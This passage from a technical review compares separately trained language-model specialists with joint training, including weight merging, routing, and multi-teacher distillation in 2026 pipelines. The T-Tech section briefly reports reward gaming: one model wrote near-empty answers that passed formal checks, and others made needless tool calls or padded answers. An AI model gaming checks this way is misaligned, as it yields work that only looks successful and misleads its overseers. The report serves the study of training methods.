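This could save a lot of work for a developer who adds abilities over time. Suppose each of ten domains takes one unit of training. Adding them one by one takes ten units with separate specialists, but 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units if the developer retrains on all the data so far after each addition. Nothing is saved if all ten datasets are ready at the start, because one joint run also takes ten units. A developer who switches to a better base model must also train every specialist again.

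Each specialist also needed training in the same general skills. A mathematics specialist fine-tuned only on mathematics scored 25.8 overall, worse than the original assistant. Mixing in general instruction data raised this to 36.8, so Morrison and colleagues did the same for every specialist.

### Why the specialists start from a generalist

All these methods normally start the specialists from a shared checkpoint, which avoids repeating the early training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), also gives a mathematical reason. The units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. A network with *L* layers of *n* units each can therefore store the same function in (*n*!)^*L* arrangements, and two networks that start from different random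 weights will almost certainly settle on different ones.

Two tiny networks can both compute 3*a* + 5*b* with their units in different orders. In the first, unit 1 holds *a*, unit 2 holds *b*, and the output weights are 3 and 5. In the second, the units are swapped and the output weights are 5 and 3. Averaging their weights gives a network in which both units hold (*a* + *b*)/2 and both output weights are 4, so it computes 4*a* + 4*b* instead of 3*a* + 5*b*. Copies of one checkpoint avoid this problem because their units already have set roles when separate training begins, and the copies tend to keep the same arrangement.

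A shared start also keeps the specialists near each other. Song and Zheng give a bound on the damage from averaging two models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The average's loss exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most

(*c*/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where *c* limits how sharply the loss curves. If the models move twice as far apart, the possible damage is four times as large.

When Li and colleagues averaged specialists that had no seed phase, the perplexity was in the thousands, even though the specialists had started from identical random parameters. Sharing a starting point therefore isn't enough if the model hasn't learned anything by then. With a seed phase, averaging eight specialists equally gave a usable model, but it was still much worse than joint training (perplexity 18.0 against 14.2, for 1.3 billion parameters).

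Equal averaging fails here simply because it dilutes what each specialist learned. If training raises a parameter by 0.8 in one of eight specialists and doesn't change it in the others, the average rises by only 0.1. Li and colleagues lowered the perplexity to 13.4 by giving more weight to the specialists that suited the text. Averaging can also fail when models with a good shared starting point are trained separately for a long time. When Morrison and colleagues averaged ordinary models that had been through separate mid-training, the result scored 6.5 overall and barely functioned. Without mid-training, the average scored 36.9.

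A router avoids most of this damage by leaving the specialized layers unchanged, and combining only the specialists' predictions avoids all of it. Li and colleagues' specialists with no seed phase were useless when their weights were averaged but worked quite well when each made its own predictions. A shared checkpoint therefore helps when combining outputs and is close to essential when combining weights.

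The usual methods combine at least some of the specialists' weights, so the specialists start as copies of one generalist. In BTX, most of the training happened before the copies separated. Llama-2 had been trained on 2 trillion tokens by then, and the copies processed 453 billion more apart. Li and colleagues found that giving about 40–60% of the compute to the shared seed phase worked best, although giving it only 10% still helped a lot. This fits Barnett's point that specialists should share their groundwork.

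### Equal-compute tests on small models

Li and colleagues trained a joint model and a set of eight specialists for the same total number of updates, including the seed phase. With 1.3 billion parameters per model, the joint model had a perplexity of 16.3 and the specialists had 14.6 across 16 domains, half of which were new to all the models. The specialists also had lower perplexity at the three smaller sizes.

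Some of that advantage comes from using more parameters. The eight specialists have 10.4 billion in total, and the system may run all of them for every word. On the eight familiar domains, the full set reached 13.0, compared with 14.2 for the joint model. Running only the most suitable specialist, which takes no more compute than running the joint model, gave 13.8, which is still better than joint training but keeps only a third of the gain.

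The benefit depended on dividing the data by subject. When Li and colleagues divided the same text at random, the eight models together had a perplexity of 18.9, worse than the single joint model. This is good evidence that the subjects were separable enough for specialization to help.

The same study also tests Drexler's original claim more closely. The specialists without a seed phase, which had learned everything separately, reached 15.6 across the 16 domains, better than the joint model but worse than specialists with a common start. Their lead over the joint model was tiny at two of the four sizes, and making predictions required all eight specialists. Still, the result shows that learning language eight times was less wasteful than it sounds, at least when the alternative was a single small model with less room for all eight domains.

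Li and colleagues' most striking result is weaker evidence. Their 64 specialists, each with 350 million parameters, matched a 1.3-billion-parameter joint model that had used about 2.5 times the compute. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate training, because Li and colleagues deliberately left the compute unequal and the joint model was larger than any one specialist.

Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, ran a more direct comparison on Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints from throughout training. Kumaresan took a 410-million-parameter checkpoint from 7% of the way through pretraining and trained three copies for 2,000 steps each, one on code, one on science and one on fiction. A simple router was then trained for 500 steps on a mixture. For comparison, Kumaresan trained a single copy for 6,000 steps on equal amounts of all three kinds of text. The table gives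 the loss on new text, where lower is better.

| Model | Code | Science | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before specialization | 2.087 | 2.892 | 2.974 | 2.651 |
| Best single specialist (fiction) | 2.102 | 2.890 | 2.219 | 2.404 |
| Plain average of the weights | 2.014 | 2.732 | 2.711 | 2.486 |
| Joint training | 1.964 | 2.639 | 2.083 | 2.229 |
| Fused specialists | 1.879 | 2.557 | 2.219 | 2.218 |

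The fused system's lead is only 0.5%. It did better on code and science, where joint training required compromises, but worse on fiction. The joint model was trained on about as much fiction as the fiction specialist, so its advantage there suggests transfer from the other two domains. By these figures, joint training would be better overall if fiction made up more than about 38% of the work.

The router gave more than 99.9% of the weight to the right specialist, and the fused system matched each specialist in its own domain almost exactly. In effect, the system sent each input to the right specialist, which is useful but doesn't show whether it can combine their skills.

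Other versions of the test gave similar results. With 1 billion parameters, the fused system's loss was 2.090 and the joint model's was 2.097. With medical, legal and patent text at the smaller size, the losses were 2.418 and 2.462. The differences are too small to matter much in practice. On standard tests of reasoning and knowledge at 1 billion parameters, the fused system averaged 49.6%, the joint model 49.3%, and the checkpoint that both started from 50.6%. Each specialist was also trained on only about 8 million tokens, compared with the hundreds of billions in BTX.

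A larger model trained jointly on all three domains did better than either, with a loss of 2.143. It had 1.4 billion parameters, so the same 6,000 steps took about three and a half times the computation, which makes the comparison unequal. The comparison is fairer on size, because the fused system runs all three specialists, which together have about 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone who can pool the data and has enough computing power for the extra training would do better with the larger model.

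Running all three specialists made the fused system 2.9 times as slow as a single model at 410 million parameters and 3.4 times as slow at 1 billion. Kumaresan tried to avoid this by running only the chosen specialist's layers, but at the smaller size the loss became worse than before specialization. This is hard to reconcile with his finding that the loss was the same 2.218 when he sent each domain's text directly to its own specialist and ran nothing else. The slowdown may therefore come from the design of this router, which reads every specialist's internal states, rather than from fusion itself.

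KALAVAI also worked when the specialists had different starting points, because it combines their outputs. In a separate test, specialists started from checkpoints at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps gave a loss of 2.036, compared with 2.015 when they all started from the same checkpoint. However, the router's choices between specialists were less confident, and the test was mild because the checkpoints all came from a single training run.

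### Can developers predict the gain?

Kumaresan also proposes a rule for deciding whether fusion is worth the trouble. "Divergence" here means how much the specialists improve on the original checkpoint in their own domains, as an average percentage, and the gain is the fused system's improvement over the best single specialist across all the domains. The rule is

gain ≈ 0.82 × divergence − 2.72.

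At 15% divergence, the rule gives a gain of 9.6%, but Kumaresan puts it at about 7.5% in his abstract. He measured a gain close to 7.5% at about 15% divergence, so the rule overestimates the gain at the point he uses to illustrate it.

Kumaresan fitted the rule to six data points, and the 95% confidence interval for its slope runs from 0.35 to 1.28. A seventh test, not used in the fit, had 20 specialists and a divergence of 15.7%. The rule predicted a gain of 10.1%, but the actual gain was 16.7%.

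Simple arithmetic explains most of the pattern. Suppose there are *k* domains, and each specialist improves performance in its own domain by *d* percent and leaves the others unchanged. Each specialist then raises the overall average by *d*/*k* percent, while a system that always picks the right specialist raises it by *d* percent. The system's gain over a single specialist is therefore *d*(1 − 1/*k*), which the table compares with Kumaresan's rule.

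| Test | Specialists | Divergence | Measured gain | Kumaresan's rule | *d*(1 − 1/*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 2 | 3.2% | 1.1% | −0.1% | 1.6% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 8.7% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 3 | 15.3% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 3 | 15.7% | 7.7% | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| Medical, legal and patent text | 3 | 18.5% | 10.2% | 12.4% | 12.3% |
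| Three languages and code | 4 | 25.7% | 21.8% | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Ten languages and ten other domains | 20 | 15.7% | 16.7% | 10.1% | 14.9% |

The arithmetic has no fitted constants, yet it does about as well as the rule on the first six tests and much better on the seventh. With more domains, each specialist covers a smaller share of them, so the fused system looks better by comparison, but the rule does not include the number of specialists.

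Kumaresan's average gain of 21.8% in the test with three languages and code leaves out one of the three runs. In that run, the router sent Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist, and the gain fell to 6.1%. Including it would lower the average to about 16.6%.

Both formulas measure the gain over a single specialist, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to train specialists or a joint model. At 410 million parameters, the fused system beat the best specialist by 7.7% and the joint model by 0.5%.

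### Where the evidence stops

Tests on larger models are fewer and harder to interpret. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared BTX with a Llama-2 7B model trained jointly on the same data. BTX averaged 47.9 and the joint model 44.5, but BTX uses 11.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 6.7 billion for the joint model.

*Sparse upcycling* is a fairer comparison for BTX. It copies one model's feedforward layers to make a mixture of experts, then trains everything jointly. The final architecture is the same, so the main difference is whether the experts were first trained separately. Sparse upcycling used slightly more processor time than BTX and averaged 47.3, which was 0.6 points lower. BTX's lead came mostly from code, where it scored 34.0 against 30.7, and it was slightly behind in mathematics and general knowledge.

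Even this small lead may be partly due to the software. Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave both methods the same processor time, in which BTX performed roughly 40% more arithmetic (counted as active parameters times tokens) because its separate copies trained more efficiently. They note that they used a simple implementation of mixture-of-experts training and that a better one would speed up both methods. It would probably help sparse upcycling more, since that method spends all its time on this kind of training, while BTX spends 23%. Separate training does save processor time, but the saving depends on how efficiently developers can run joint training.

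FlexOlmo also beat a standard mixture-of-experts model that used the same number of training operations and had no restrictions on its data. This is encouraging, because people usually assume that keeping data apart reduces performance. BAR's result is more mixed, and its comparison doesn't hold compute equal. BAR scored 49.1, against 47.8 for a single model post-trained again on all the domains. A model that also repeated mid-training scored 50.5, mainly because it was much better at code (59.6 against 49.9), though BAR was better at safety (94.0 against 90.4). BAR's score also falls to 36.8 when only three of its five experts run, so it needs far more computation per token than the single models.

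The largest models in these studies have 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active per token. Tests that start from scratch stop at 1.3 billion per specialist. KALAVAI's comparisons with joint training stop at 1 billion, since Kumaresan tested fusion at 6.9 billion but no joint model. The leading generalists are far larger, and the benefit may be smaller at that size because, as the multilingual experiments suggested, larger models have less trouble fitting many domains into one set of parameters. Better starting models may also leave less for specialists to add. When Kumaresan started from a fully trained 1-billion-parameter checkpoint, the gain over the best specialist fell from 7.5% to 0.4%. But it stayed at 7.5% for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model and 5.2% for the 6.9-billion-parameter one, so the decline at 1 billion may not be typical.

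## Specialists trained apart and distilled into one model

A fused system grows with each specialist a developer adds, but in 2026 several language model developers adopted a method that produces one model of ordinary size. They copy a partly trained model, train each copy by reinforcement learning in its own domain, and distill all the copies into a single student. DeepSeek mixed its domains during reinforcement learning when it built R1. For its latest models, it replaced the mixed stage entirely with distillation from specialists, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

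### From one model to many and back

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, and Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) also describe this approach.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Specialist teachers | What the student gets from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 309 billion (15 billion) | A group covering coding, search, tool use, mathematics, reasoning and safety | The probability of each token the student wrote, plus a reward for correct results |
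| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | More than ten | The probabilities of all possible tokens |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion (15 billion) | Twelve | The probabilities of all possible tokens |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion (13 billion) | Seven | The probability of each token the student wrote |

DeepSeek calls its specialists experts, but they are whole models and have nothing to do with the experts inside a mixture-of-experts network.

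The developers divide the work in different ways. Upstage has separate teachers for safety and for abstention, which means declining to answer when the model doesn't know. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, each with a different penalty on long answers. Motif grouped 13 kinds of automatic check into six reinforcement learning runs, so some of its specialists were trained against more than one kind at once. It made a seventh teacher, for software engineering, by fine-tuning on successful solutions.

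The copies also separate late in training. Upstage fine-tunes one model on everything and gives it a round of reinforcement learning on many subjects before making any specialists. Xiaomi and Motif split the model into specialists after general fine-tuning, and DeepSeek does so after pretraining.

### One prompt, one teacher

The last stage is *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, and it repeats these steps many thousands of times:

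1. The developer draws a prompt from one domain, such as a mathematics problem.
2. The student writes an answer, including any mistakes.
3. The prompt's domain label decides which teacher sees the answer.
4. At every position in the answer, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each possible next token, given what the student had written up to then.
5. A gradient update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

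The student writes the answers itself because the teacher's answers seldom contain the student's typical mistakes. If it trained only on the teacher's answers, it would never have practiced continuing after a mistake of its own. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, traces the method to older research on this mismatch. Zhang also notes that the teacher must evaluate half-finished answers containing errors it would not have made, and its feedback on them can be unreliable.

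Let *p* be the student's probabilities for the next token and *q* the teacher's. The student minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln [*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Training averages this over the positions in an answer and over the prompts.

Suppose the student has written "3*x* = 12, so *x* =" and only three continuations are possible.

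| Next token | Student | Teacher | Student's share × ln(student/teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.54 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.07 |

The divergence is 0.36. It falls to 0.12 if an update moves the student's probabilities to 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07, and it reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

"Reverse" means the divergence is weighted by the student's probabilities, so it mainly penalizes the student for writing things to which the teacher gives low probability. It penalizes the student less for never using some of the teacher's alternatives. If a teacher splits its probability equally between two methods of proof and the student always picks the same one, the reverse divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69, while the forward divergence, which is weighted by the teacher's probabilities, is infinite.

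Xiaomi and Motif use a version that needs less computation because it scores only the token the student wrote. If the student wrote "9", the signal is ln(0.05/0.30) = −1.79, which makes "9" less likely next time. If it wrote "4", the signal is ln(0.90/0.60) = +0.41. Averaged over the student's own choices, the signal is −0.36, the divergence with its sign reversed, so both versions push the student in the same direction on average. This version is noisier, though, and Zhang points out that a negative signal marks a token to avoid without identifying a better one.

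### What the developers say they are avoiding

Xiaomi's main complaint about ordinary post-training is interference, which it calls the "see-saw" effect. DeepSeek likewise says distillation avoids the performance loss that often occurs when developers merge weights or mix domains in reinforcement learning.

Motif gives more practical reasons for training specialists separately. Its checks differ greatly in how long they take and how much the rewards vary. A program can check many mathematics answers as soon as the model writes them, but an attempt at an office task may run for 45 minutes, and then another language model has to compare the finished documents with a reference. Motif also didn't want a fault in one reward to get mixed up with faults in others.

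Distillation plausibly helps with these problems because it puts every domain on a common scale. During reinforcement learning, spreadsheet tasks and proofs produce rewards that differ in meaning and noise. During distillation, both produce the same kind of number at every token, without the slow checks. Upstage adds that distillation needs only one answer per prompt, whereas its reinforcement learning method has to compare several. But updates from different teachers can still conflict because they change the same parameters.

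The developers give these reasons for choosing the method, but little evidence that joint training would have done worse. DeepSeek does not report measuring the loss it says it avoids, and Motif does not describe a run that trained one model against all its checks. Xiaomi even reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved its model's mathematics and general reasoning, which is some evidence of transfer.

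### How close the student comes to its teachers

Xiaomi did compare the student with its teachers. The table covers the benchmarks on which at least one specialist beat the model the student started from. The last column gives the student's improvement as a share of the specialist's.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best specialist | Student after | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
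| HMMT (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

The student slightly beat the best specialist on five of the seven. Distillation may not fully explain this, because Xiaomi also rewarded the student for correct results, which could let it surpass a teacher. Upstage left this reward out on purpose, accepting that its student would at best match the specialists.

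Web research is the clear failure. Its teacher learned by fine-tuning on examples, while the teachers for the other six learned by reinforcement learning, which usually changes a model less. On five more benchmarks, no specialist beat the starting model. The creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, while the score on hard general prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1. The result is good overall, but Xiaomi's statement that the method "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains" is too strong.

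The headline results for DeepSeek-V4, Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 compare the finished models with rival models. They show that the method can produce a competitive generalist, but they don't separate how strong the specialist teachers were from how well the final model learned from them.

### Merged specialists against joint reinforcement learning

A direct test of the developers' claim comes from the Russian company T-Tech, which wanted one model to replace the many that its internal applications used. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned it on all the domains together. They then trained one copy of the resulting model on general chat, one on following instructions precisely and one on calling software tools. Instead of using distillation, they merged the three copies' weights by spherical interpolation,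 which moves from one set of weights to another along an arc instead of a straight line.

For comparison, they trained two models on all three rewards at once. One started from the same fine-tuned model as the specialists. The other started from the finished chat specialist and had 1.7 times the training budget of the other runs.

| Model | Public chat test | Company chat test | Following instructions | Tool calls, English | Tool calls, Russian |
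|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 92.5 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 68.6 | 58.2 |
| Specialist in that skill | 95.3 | 70.7 | 82.7 | 72.3 | 66.7 |
| Merged specialists | 93.9 | 69.6 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 66.0 |
| Joint, from the same start | 94.0 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 60.9 |
| Joint, from the chat specialist, 1.7 × budget | 94.7 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 65.3 |

From the same starting point, the joint model was slightly better at chat but five points worse at Russian tool calls, and interference left it worse at following instructions than before training. The second joint model nearly matched the merged model, scoring less than a point higher in chat, less than a point lower in tool calls, and 1.3 points lower in following instructions. When Tsymboi and colleagues repeated the merge with five slightly different sets of specialists, the standard deviation was about 0.7 points for the chat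 scores and 0.3 for the instruction score, so of these three differences, only the one in following instructions looks solid.

The merged model kept nearly all of the gain in tool calls, but only half the gain on the public chat test and 30% of the gain in following instructions. Someone who mainly needs a model to follow instructions would do better with the specialist.

So joint training could approach the level that separate training reached. Separate training mainly avoided the search for a joint recipe that worked. Tsymboi and colleagues had first tried many combinations of starting points, mixtures and schedules on a model with 8 billion parameters. Training on instructions and tool calls together raised the instruction score from 73.1 to 80.1 but lowered the English tool score from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding the chat reward repaired the tool score but lowered the instruction score to 68.7.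 They describe joint training as "a fragile hyperparameter search that must be repeated whenever a capability is added".

Merging also requires a search, for the best order in which to combine the specialists. Combining the instruction and tool specialists first and adding the chat specialist afterward worked best. The other two orders scored three to four points lower on the company's chat test. This search takes much less compute, since each attempt needs only an evaluation and no training. Choosing the order by results on the same tests may slightly inflate the merged model's scores.

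Separate runs also made faults easier to find. Each reward had its own loophole. The instruction model learned to write almost empty answers that passed the formal checks, the tool model called tools when it didn't need them, and the chat model was prone to padding its answers. The researchers fixed each fault in the run where it appeared.

In the T-Tech study, interference appeared only during reinforcement learning. In the earlier fine-tuning, one model trained on all the data came within about a point of the single-domain models at following instructions and calling tools, and beat the chat-only model on the company's test by 66.0 to 62.2. Reinforcement learning does not always produce interference either, as the 4-billion-parameter joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* showed. The T-Tech study is stronger evidence about large models, but it covers one model family, two languages and a model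 that answers without step-by-step reasoning.

### When specialists drift away from the student

Merging and distillation both get harder as the specialists change more. Liang, Qu and colleagues deliberately studied specialists that had changed a lot (*Branch and Consolidate*, a November 2026 paper from the video company Kuaishou). They made six copies of their student model, a further-trained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and put each through large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

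To measure the drift, they compared the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens with the student's. The overlap was 86% for perception, which covers images and video, but only 69% for general reasoning. When the overlap is low, the teacher gives high probability to tokens that the student gives very little, and the student has trouble learning from the teacher.

The table compares plain distillation, Open-MOPD, and the full recipe of Liang and colleagues. Gao and colleagues proposed Open-MOPD earlier in 2026 to correct imbalance between domains.

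| Skill | Student before | Specialist | Plain distillation | Open-MOPD | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.7 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Perception | 59.3 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Business tasks with tools | 72.9 | 74.6 | 69.3 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| Business understanding | 76.9 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 78.9 |
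| Domain reasoning | 64.5 | 69.6 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| Share of the average gain | 0% | 100% | 30% | 69% | 97% |

Plain distillation transferred the specialists' skills very unevenly. The student recovered the business specialist's full gain but improved little in general reasoning, and it became worse at business tasks with tools than it had been before distillation. Open-MOPD improved on this but recovered only about a quarter of the gain in general reasoning.

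The specialists beat the original student by only 3.6 points on average, so the difference between recovering 97% of that gain and the 80% recovered by the best earlier method is 0.6 points. The average is also raised by perception, where the student beat its teacher by 1.3 points. Over the other five skills, it recovered 90% of the gain. Most of the benchmarks are internal to the company, though a second test with public models and data gave a similar result, 97.5% against 94.1% for the best earlier method.

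### What the recipe changes

Liang and colleagues begin by averaging the weights of the student and all six specialists equally. The averaged model achieves only 24% of the gain, but it is a good starting point because averaging raises the student's overlap with every teacher. They then distill on prompts that a specialist gets right and the student gets wrong, and reuse the ones the student still fails. Each teacher has equal weight in the loss. A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as a seventh teacher and keeps the student from drifting too far.

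Removing one part at a time shows how much each contributes to this stage, which recovers 91.3% of the gain.

| Change | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Start from the original student instead of the average | 71.4% |
| Use random prompts | 77.4% |
| Use only the probability of the token the student wrote | 72.6% |
| Average the loss over all tokens instead of giving each teacher equal weight | 60.7% |
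| Leave out the frozen copy | 60.8% |

Training on random prompts made the student match its teachers more closely, but it learned less. The student probably already matched them on most of these prompts, so the loss was easy to reduce without adding any ability. Developers who compare recipes only by distillation loss could easily choose the worse one.

Averaging over all tokens fails because it gives more weight to domains with longer answers. The student's answers average 5,400 tokens for business tasks with tools and 1,100 for perception. If every domain supplies the same number of prompts, the tool tasks get 30% of the total weight and perception gets 6%. Even with the extra weight, the tool tasks were the ones on which performance fell below the original student's.

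The search for the right balance between domains, which separate training was meant to avoid, therefore returns during consolidation. DeepSeek's objective, Σ *w*ᵢ*D*(*p* ‖ *q*ᵢ), contains a weight *w*ᵢ for every teacher, and somebody has to choose these weights. A wrong choice is easier to correct at this stage, however. Consolidation took Liang and colleagues 550 GPU-hours, or about 17 hours on their 32 chips, and they could repeat it without retraining any specialist.

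Skills also continued to interfere with each other. General reasoning still lagged after consolidation, so Liang and colleagues averaged its specialist into the student again. This brought general reasoning up to the specialist's level but moved the student away from the domain reasoning specialist. They then had to bring back the domain reasoning specialist as a second teacher, because domain reasoning would otherwise have fallen to 96.6% of its specialist's score. With both teachers, ten more updates raised general reasoning from 96.9% to 99.6% of its specialist's score, while domain reasoning fell from 100.2% to 98.9%.

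### A good start and a short distillation

In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (November 2026), Chang, Wu and colleagues also found that averaging the specialists first helps a great deal. They combined five specialists derived from the same 30-billion-parameter vision-language model. The specialists covered scientific reasoning, questions about images, reading documents, operating graphical interfaces, and understanding physical surroundings.

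Their merge adds a fifth of each specialist's changes to the original model:

θ₀ = θ_base + (1/5) Σ (θₖ − θ_base).

(It randomly drops some of the changes before adding them, and scales up the rest to compensate.) Chang and colleagues then compared several starting points, giving each the same 50 updates of distillation. The scores are averages over 19 benchmarks, with each of the five domains weighted equally.

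| Starting point | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| One model fine-tuned on all five domains | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Document specialist alone | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Equal merge of all five | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Merge with hand-tuned proportions | 68.5 | 69.8 |
| Best specialist in each domain | 70.9 | – |

Before any distillation, the equal merge was already better than the original model was after 50 updates. Distillation then closed 67% of the remaining gap to the specialists, compared with 27% for Open-MOPD on the same budget, a difference of about 1.3 points. Liang and colleagues measure from the original model, and by that measure the final student recovered 91% of the specialists' gain.

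In the second row, the jointly fine-tuned model did worse than the specialist in every domain. But all the specialists were trained with reinforcement learning and the joint model was not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate training.

The document specialist began as the jointly fine-tuned model and then had reinforcement learning on documents only. Alone, it beat the equal merge of all five specialists, 68.4 to 67.6, and it worked equally well as a starting point for distillation. The specialist in graphical interfaces also began from joint fine-tuning, and these two were the strongest of the five overall. The three trained only on their own domains averaged between 56.0 and 59.8. Broad joint fine-tuning followed by narrow reinforcement learning seems to have worked better than narrow training throughout.

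The two November papers disagree about how carefully training must be balanced across domains. Chang and colleagues average the loss over all tokens, which lowered Liang and colleagues' results by 31 percentage points, and found that drawing equal numbers of prompts from each domain worked as well as any more elaborate scheme. The papers probably differ because Liang's specialists had drifted further from the student. Simple merging recovered 74% of the gain for Chang's specialists and 24% for Liang's, which left much less for distillation to recover in Chang's case. Chang and colleagues also cite Xie and colleagues, who found that merging alone recovered most of the gains for text specialists trained from a shared base. Developers can use a simple recipe if their specialists remain close to the student, but probably not if the specialists have been through long separate training.

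### The cost of keeping a dozen teachers

Every teacher in the large pipelines is as big as the student. One model with 250 billion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, so Upstage's twelve teachers would need 6 terabytes. They can't all fit on the processors at once, so Upstage keeps one there and the others in ordinary memory, and groups prompts by teacher to swap them less often. DeepSeek loads its teachers from shared storage and sorts the training examples for the same reason.

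The number of teachers hardly affects the amount of computation, because each prompt goes to only one. Transferring the teachers' output to the student is harder. Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, so sending a probability for each of them at every position would take about 26 gigabytes per small batch. Upstage and DeepSeek instead send the output of the teacher's last internal layer, which in Upstage's case is 48 times smaller, and recompute the probabilities where the student is running. Motif uses only one probability per token. In the Kuaishou experiment, doing this cut 19 percentage points from the share of the gain that the student recovered, though the loss may have been smaller for Motif if its specialists were closer to their student.

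The method also restricts which models can be used. Comparing probabilities token by token is simplest when teacher and student have the same vocabulary, and averaging weights requires the same architecture. The developers' specialists meet both conditions because they are all copies of one model, but a hospital's independently built cardiology model would usually meet neither.

### Separate training in the service of a generalist

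The 2026 pipelines use the parallel training in Drexler's inference but not the coordination. Their specialists train without contact throughout reinforcement learning, and the T-Tech experiment suggests that this separation relieves a real difficulty. Afterward, the specialists don't work together as a system. The only router is a label that determines which teacher grades an answer during training, and users get one model that does all the work.

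Most of the experiments on teams of agents tested coordination without separate training. Coordination and separate training can evidently each succeed without the other, so evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

These pipelines also relieve a narrower bottleneck than the one that concerned Drexler, which was the resources needed to learn broad tasks at all. Xiaomi trained one model on 27 trillion tokens of mixed text before training any specialists, and Motif trained one on 12.5 trillion. Joint training caused difficulty later, when one model was trained on several rewards at the same time. It caused no comparable trouble in the initial training on mixed text, and little in T-Tech's fine-tuning.

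The separation may be only temporary. Xiaomi suggests starting a new generation of specialists from the distilled student, then distilling them into the next student. This cycle would resemble DiLoCo, except that each round would last an entire reinforcement learning run and distillation would replace averaging.

T-Tech's reason for wanting one model also bears on Drexler's expectation that small specialists would be cheaper to run. Each application had used whichever model suited it, and every additional model took a share of the same limited pool of processors, which raised the effective price per token. The merged model now handles half the platform's traffic, 116 million requests a month from more than 200 applications, at roughly a third of the cost per token of a model seven times its size. A few teams switched back to larger models because they needed a more capable agent than a 32-billion-parameter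 model could provide.

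## Whether separately learned skills combine on new tasks

In the distillation experiments, nearly every benchmark tested a skill that one of the teachers already had. Many real tasks need several such skills at once. Fixing a bug in a very large program, for example, requires both coding and keeping track of a long text. *Compositional generalization* is the ability to do tasks that combine skills after learning those skills only separately. A model can improve at each skill without gaining this ability.

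Tests differ in how closely the skills have to work together. *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, uses problems that a model can't solve by applying one skill and then the other. Other tests chain the skills, so the result of one becomes the input to the next. A coordinator can handle a chain by calling one specialist after another, but it has no obvious way to divide a single step that needs both skills.

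Drexler's inference depends on such combinations because they make up most of any broad capability. The twelve specialists Upstage trained can form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) notes that the number of possible skill chains grows exponentially with their length. Twelve skills can form 20,736 chains of four steps. No developer can train a specialist for every combination, so most have to work without being trained specifically.

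### Consolidated models on composed tasks

The most direct test of consolidated models is *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, a November 2026 study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. They used multi-teacher distillation to teach two skills at a time to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They paired coding with agent work (calling software tools), mathematics with long context, and coding with long context. They then tested each distilled model on tasks that needed both skills, and compared it with the same model trained by joint reinforcement learning on both kinds of problem.

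| Composed task | Original model | Distilled student | Joint reinforcement learning | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software as an agent | 6.6 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Mathematics in long texts (two tests) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Questions about long code | 44.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 |

On the component skills, the students improved on the original model by 0.48% to 22.46%, depending on the pair. On the composed tasks, they remained 18.19% to 24.34% below the best teacher. These ranges are hard to compare because the first is measured from the original model and the second from the teacher. The study's averages for mathematics imply that distillation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the original model and the teachers on the component skills, but less than a tenth of the gap on the composed tasks.

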